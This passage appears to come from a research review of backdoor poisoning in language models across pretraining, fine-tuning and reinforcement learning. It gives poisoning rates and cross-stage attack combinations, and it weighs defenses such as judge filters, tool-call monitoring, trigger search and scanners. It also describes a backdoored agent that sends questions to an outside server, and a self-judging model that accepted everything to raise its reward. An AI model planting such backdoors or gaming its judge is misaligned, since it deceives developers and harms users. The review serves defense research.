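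When the reward is noisy, some triggered prompts don't reinforce the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Rando and Tramèr's reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered test pairs and the safer one higher in 42.5%, a gap of 15 points. At 5%, the gap was about 44 points. The higher rate therefore gave the policy ten times as many triggered prompts and a much more consistent signal from each. An automatic check gives a more consistent reward from the start.

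Narrow behaviors require less poisoned data, as Rando and Tramèr found with prompts about murder and Lai and colleagues found with a triggered habit. However, the resulting backdoor is less useful to the attacker or works only for people who know the trigger.

Poisoning an earlier training stage also reduces the number of poisoned samples needed in a later one. In Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model, 22 poisoned SFT examples cut the number of preference pairs needed for a 100% success rate with DPO from about 850 to 425. A developer who counts poisoned samples separately at each stage would underestimate this attack.

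The developer chooses the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data, and these choices can greatly change how many poisoned samples are enough. Pathmanathan and colleagues' 212 selected pairs, for instance, needed more than two passes. An attacker who doesn't know these settings can't work out the minimum in advance and would have to supply many extra samples, which gives a defender more to find.

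### How far the numbers extend to the largest models

No model of known size in the table has more than 14 billion parameters. Reflection's Beam, which also went through reinforcement learning, has 501 billion, about 36 times as many. GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5 are commercial models of undisclosed size, and neither was its developer's largest.

The pretraining result is the best basis for extrapolating to larger models, since the number of poisoned samples needed stayed the same while model size grew more than twentyfold. It would be surprising if that number became proportional to the amount of training data at 100 billion parameters. But Souly and colleagues trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, and developers often use many more. They also planted only simple behaviors, and say that more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an agent, may need more data.

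For reinforcement learning, results conflict on whether larger models are easier to backdoor. Guo and colleagues' attack became weaker as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they used the same 200 prompts at every size, so their results don't show how the minimum amount of poisoned data changes. Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack through PPO failed on their smallest model and worked on larger ones, while Rando and Tramèr found the same threshold at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed fewer poisoned examples than Qwen3-8B, but Lai and colleagues point out that the two models also differ in architecture and fine-tuning.

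Size may not be the main difference. A large developer can mix safety training into the same run, which works against the backdoor, or sample more completions per prompt, which exposes the model to each poisoned prompt more times. These results are good evidence against assuming that a large dataset makes a few hundred poisoned samples harmless, but they don't show that 200 prompts would be enough to plant a backdoor in one of the largest models.

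## Detecting and blocking planted behavior

A developer can reject poisoned data before training, notice a planted behavior as it spreads during training, or search the finished model for it. Detection tends to get harder at each stage, because incoming data often contain the trigger, sometimes alongside the planted behavior, while an auditor who has only the finished model must guess both. Researchers have mostly tested defenses on backdoors from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so there is little evidence on how well they work against backdoors planted through reinforcement learning.

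### Who writes the prompt and who ranks the answers

The attack in Rando and colleagues' 2024 competition relies on the same labeler writing a prompt and ranking the answers. A company can separate the two tasks by having someone else, chosen at random, do the ranking.

Suppose 5% of the labelers work for the attacker, and the dataset has 42,500 comparisons, with the trigger in about 2,125 prompts. The attacker's labelers rank only about 106 of those prompts. Honest labelers rank the other 2,019 and prefer the safer answer, so the reward model trains on 19 correct labels next to the trigger for every false one. It would then be unlikely to learn that the trigger reverses which answer is preferred.

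This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it helps only a company that collects its own labels, because someone who uploads a finished preference dataset controls both the prompts and the rankings.

### Filtering completions from outside contributors

Blagoev and colleagues tested two filters on the four behaviors they had planted through shared completions. They had already tried a simpler defense, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it barely slowed the attack and hampered honest learning. They also chose not to discard completions with unusual rewards, because early in training a model learns the task from its few lucky successes.

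In the first filter, each participant runs an incoming completion through their own copy of the model and rejects it if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. Honest participants sampled only from those 50, so their completions should be accepted. The check takes a single pass through the model but requires all participants to have the same model.

The second filter is a judge, a separate 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It reads each solution, writes a critique, and accepts or rejects the solution. The judge doesn't need to match the model in training, so this filter also works when participants train different models.

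| Planted behavior | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Stopped | Stopped |
| The attacker's code library | Stopped | Stopped |
| A false sum | Not stopped | Spread until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Longer answers | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The false sum passes the likelihood check because "5" is among the model's 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". Long answers pass both filters because the model wrote them itself and they are correct. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task, which could also cut off legitimate solutions to hard problems.

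A completion that the judge rejects stays in its group with a reward of zero, so training pushes against it. In a group of 12 with three poisoned correct solutions, three honest correct ones and six wrong ones, each poisoned solution has an advantage of +1 without the judge. If the judge rejects all three, their advantage falls to −0.58 and that of the honest correct ones rises to +1.73. This penalty may be how the models unlearned the false sum. However, the judge also penalizes any honest correct solution that it rejects by mistake.

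Blagoev and colleagues measured those mistakes with 100 poisoned completions from each of two attacks, judging each completion four times. The last column shows what the measured rates would mean for a batch of 250 completions poisoned with the phrase and 750 honest ones if the developer discards whatever the judge rejects.

| Judge | Accepts the phrase | Accepts the false sum | Accepts honest solutions | Poison left in the batch |
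|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, writes a criticism first | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% | 1.6% |
| 14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% | 23.2% |
| 7B, writes a criticism first | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% | 13.2% |
| 32B, writes a criticism first | 37% | 1.23% | 96% | 11.4% |

The best judge lets through about 9 of the 250 poisoned completions and 561 of the 750 honest ones. This reduces the poisoned share of the batch from 25% to 1.6%, but it also removes a quarter of the honest completions. The larger judge was better at arithmetic, but its criticism often left out the irrelevant phrase.

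The honest solutions in this test came from the GSM8K math dataset, not from a model in training, so the loss of honest work could be larger or smaller in practice. Keeping the share of poisoned completions low would probably stop the phrase, which failed to spread when few completions contained it. It might not stop the false sum, which spread almost as well when the attacker contributed less.

Using the model being trained as its own judge failed completely. At first the model wrote mostly gibberish and seldom reached a verdict. Later it accepted everything, because nothing rewarded it for a correct verdict and accepting high-scoring completions raised its reward. Blagoev and colleagues leave open how well either filter would work against an attacker who knew about it.

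Reproducible generation would be a stricter check. If every participant has the same model, the random seed is public and the computation gives identical results on every machine, anyone can regenerate a completion and compare it word for word. Blagoev and colleagues argue that this could be a perfect defense when all models are identical, but they did not build it. The system would also have to assign the seeds to stop the long answers, because the attacker picked them from many genuine outputs.

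### Watching the training run

Filters on incoming data can't catch a behavior that is already in the model when reinforcement learning begins. Lai and colleagues tested whether existing tools would detect such a case, in which clean training amplified a model's habit of forwarding questions to an outside server. They ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on 409 transcripts, 1% of those from a Claude Haiku 4.5 training run. It flagged 13, none of which was a server call. This is unsurprising, because sending a math question to a server is not toxic.

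Lai and colleagues then used Claude Haiku as an auditor on a 1% sample and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts, one of them correctly. They expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would do better, but the auditor's instructions already told it to look for requests to outside addresses, so the result is some evidence against that. The paper doesn't give the number of server calls in the sample, so it is hard to say how much the auditor missed.

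A developer can find server calls without a language model's judgment, because each call leaves an exact record. A program can list every command and outside address in the completions and alert someone when a new one starts to recur. In the Qwen3-8B run, a full log would presumably have contained such calls about 60 steps before the reported call rate rose above zero.

Lai and colleagues recommend monitoring tool use during and after reinforcement learning, but they did not test a monitor. Agents try many odd commands for innocent reasons, so a monitor could raise many false alarms. It would also have to give warning early, because the version without a trigger could send the attacker thousands of training prompts before it became conspicuous.

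Cutting off network access is simpler and doesn't require detecting anything, since calling the server then earns no reward. It doesn't stop poisoned prompts or completions, which need no connection, and it is awkward for developers who want agents to learn to use the web.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

An auditor with only the finished model can try to find a string that sets off the backdoor. Rando and colleagues set this task in a competition with five poisoned models. Participants knew that the planted behavior was compliance with harmful requests, and they had a clean reward model to score the answers. They were also given hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

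One of the 12 valid entries found one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The organizers added up the average reward under each team's five strings, with lower totals meaning more harmful answers. The total was +12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The top three teams' strings totaled −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

The best two teams relied on having five models to compare. All five came from the same base model, so most tokens had nearly the same internal vector in each, but the vectors for the tokens in a model's own trigger had shifted. For four of the models, the winning team used these shifts to narrow 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. That reduced the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to under a billion, few enough for a guided random search.

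Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender rarely has such sibling models. They also poisoned the models at a rate of 25%, five times what had been enough for a working backdoor, which may have made the triggers easier to find.

A string that sets off a backdoor may not be the trigger the attacker planted. In one model, the winning team's string shared no tokens with the real trigger and produced worse answers than the real trigger did. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger set off the backdoors it tested. Finding such a string helps an auditor show that something is wrong, but blocking it may leave the real trigger working.

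*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods for a more realistic defender, who has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The team built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all by fine-tuning. Their simplest method tries about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to build a string never found the trigger and produced general jailbreak strings instead.

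The look-up gave a better result than a real search would, because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts also requires generating 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of tokens would require 86 billion. The method could not find long instructions like those that Lai and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used as triggers.

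Models that are easy to jailbreak cause another problem. In a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token already drew harmful answers 53% of the time, so a high success rate proved little. Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that the trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism. They compute

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}, \qquad \sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert$$

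where $B$ measures how strongly the model's internal state points toward refusal, $\theta$ stands for the weights of its last layers, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ added and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. The quantity $\sigma_1$ is large when small changes to the input strongly affect how refusal depends on the weights. A low $\rho$ means that the candidate weakens this connection. Keeping only candidates with a $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

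### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner works without prior knowledge of the planted behavior. It gets the model to reproduce memorized poisoned examples, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, that result is still consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code.

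Broad triggers may leave less text for the scanner to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used short random samples and did not run the whole scanner. Reinforcement learning may pose a similar problem, since the model trains on its own completions and need not memorize any text the attacker wrote.

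### Blocking a backdoor without finding its trigger

Some defenses try to weaken any backdoor, whatever its trigger. Guo and colleagues tested four of them on Qwen2.5-3B, against both the backdoor they had planted with 200 reinforcement-learning prompts and one planted with 200 supervised fine-tuning samples. RPO and Self-Reminder are general jailbreak defenses that add protective text to the prompt. CleanGen replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than a second model does, and CROW retrains the model so that its internal state changes more consistently from layer to layer.

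| Defense | Attack success rate, SFT backdoor | Attack success rate, reinforcement-learning backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | 23.5% | 61.0% |

Without a defense, the two backdoors succeeded on 78.8% and 68.9% of a similar set of requests. The two defenses designed for backdoors therefore worked well against the SFT backdoor and poorly against the reinforcement learning one, while the general defenses did little against either. Guo and colleagues argue that SFT creates a shallow link between trigger and answer, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the model decides.

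The difference in triggers could also explain the result, since the SFT model's trigger was a made-up word and the reinforcement learning model's was a long instruction. A defense that looks for an abrupt, unexplained change in the output might more easily catch a backdoor triggered by a made-up word, whichever training method the attacker used. Repeating the test with the same trigger in both models would separate the two explanations.

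Cutting out parts of the network is less promising. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from their models. This lowered the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made the tone negative, removing 90% of the structure sometimes made the planted behavior more common while general ability collapsed.

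Signals inside a model may be more useful for detecting a backdoor than for removing it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, they found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. The researchers also knew the trigger, which an auditor normally doesn't.

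A defender can check an agent's actions as they happen. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the agent compares every action with the reason it gave. At the end, it reconstructs the user's request from its own reasoning and compares that with the real request. Across three kinds of task and three models, the method missed between 2% and 48% of attacks and wrongly flagged between 3% and 24% of normal behavior. By comparison, retraining one agent on 3,000 clean conversations left its backdoor working 93% of the time.

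The second check runs only after the task is finished, so an attack can count as detected even though the agent has already deleted the user's data. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method struggles when the planted action fits the request, such as when an agent asked to buy sneakers always chooses one brand. They tested the method on backdoors from fine-tuning data that was half poisoned, not on any from reinforcement learning.

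### A guarantee for game-playing agents

Defenses with a mathematical guarantee exist for simpler agents. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume a defender has a poisoned policy, can't retrain it, and can observe the environment for a while without triggers. The defender finds the directions in which clean observations vary, then projects every later observation onto them. If a trigger, such as a patch in the corner of a screen, lies outside those directions, the projection removes it before the observation reaches the policy.

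The protected policy provably performs nearly as well as it would without triggers, provided the defender collects enough clean observations. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of values in each observation. The method also performed well in two Atari games.

The guarantee depends on the trigger being unlike anything in normal play, so it would not cover the cross of ordinary lava squares that Ashcraft and Karra used. It is also hard to see the equivalent for a chat model, since a trigger such as "marigold" is an ordinary word in an ordinary sentence.

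### Why testing one stage at a time misleads

Ordinary ability tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models matched clean ones at writing terminal commands after each of SFT, DPO and GRPO. Hughes and colleagues found shifts of up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but they compared each model with a clean version of itself, which most auditors don't have.

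Testing each dataset for poison separately can also give false reassurance, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". In their PPO experiments, poison in either of two datasets looked harmless alone, but the combination produced a backdoored model. Two teams that each checked one dataset would therefore both approve their data. A developer has to test the two datasets together, in the order training will use them.

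The same applies to a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning. If a planted behavior appears in one completion out of a thousand, a test of 500 completions has a 61% chance of missing it, and a developer would need about 3,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Lai and colleagues started from rates this low and warn developers not to treat a clean result before reinforcement learning as a guarantee. A developer therefore has to repeat the test afterward. A triggered behavior will usually show up only if the test prompts contain the trigger.
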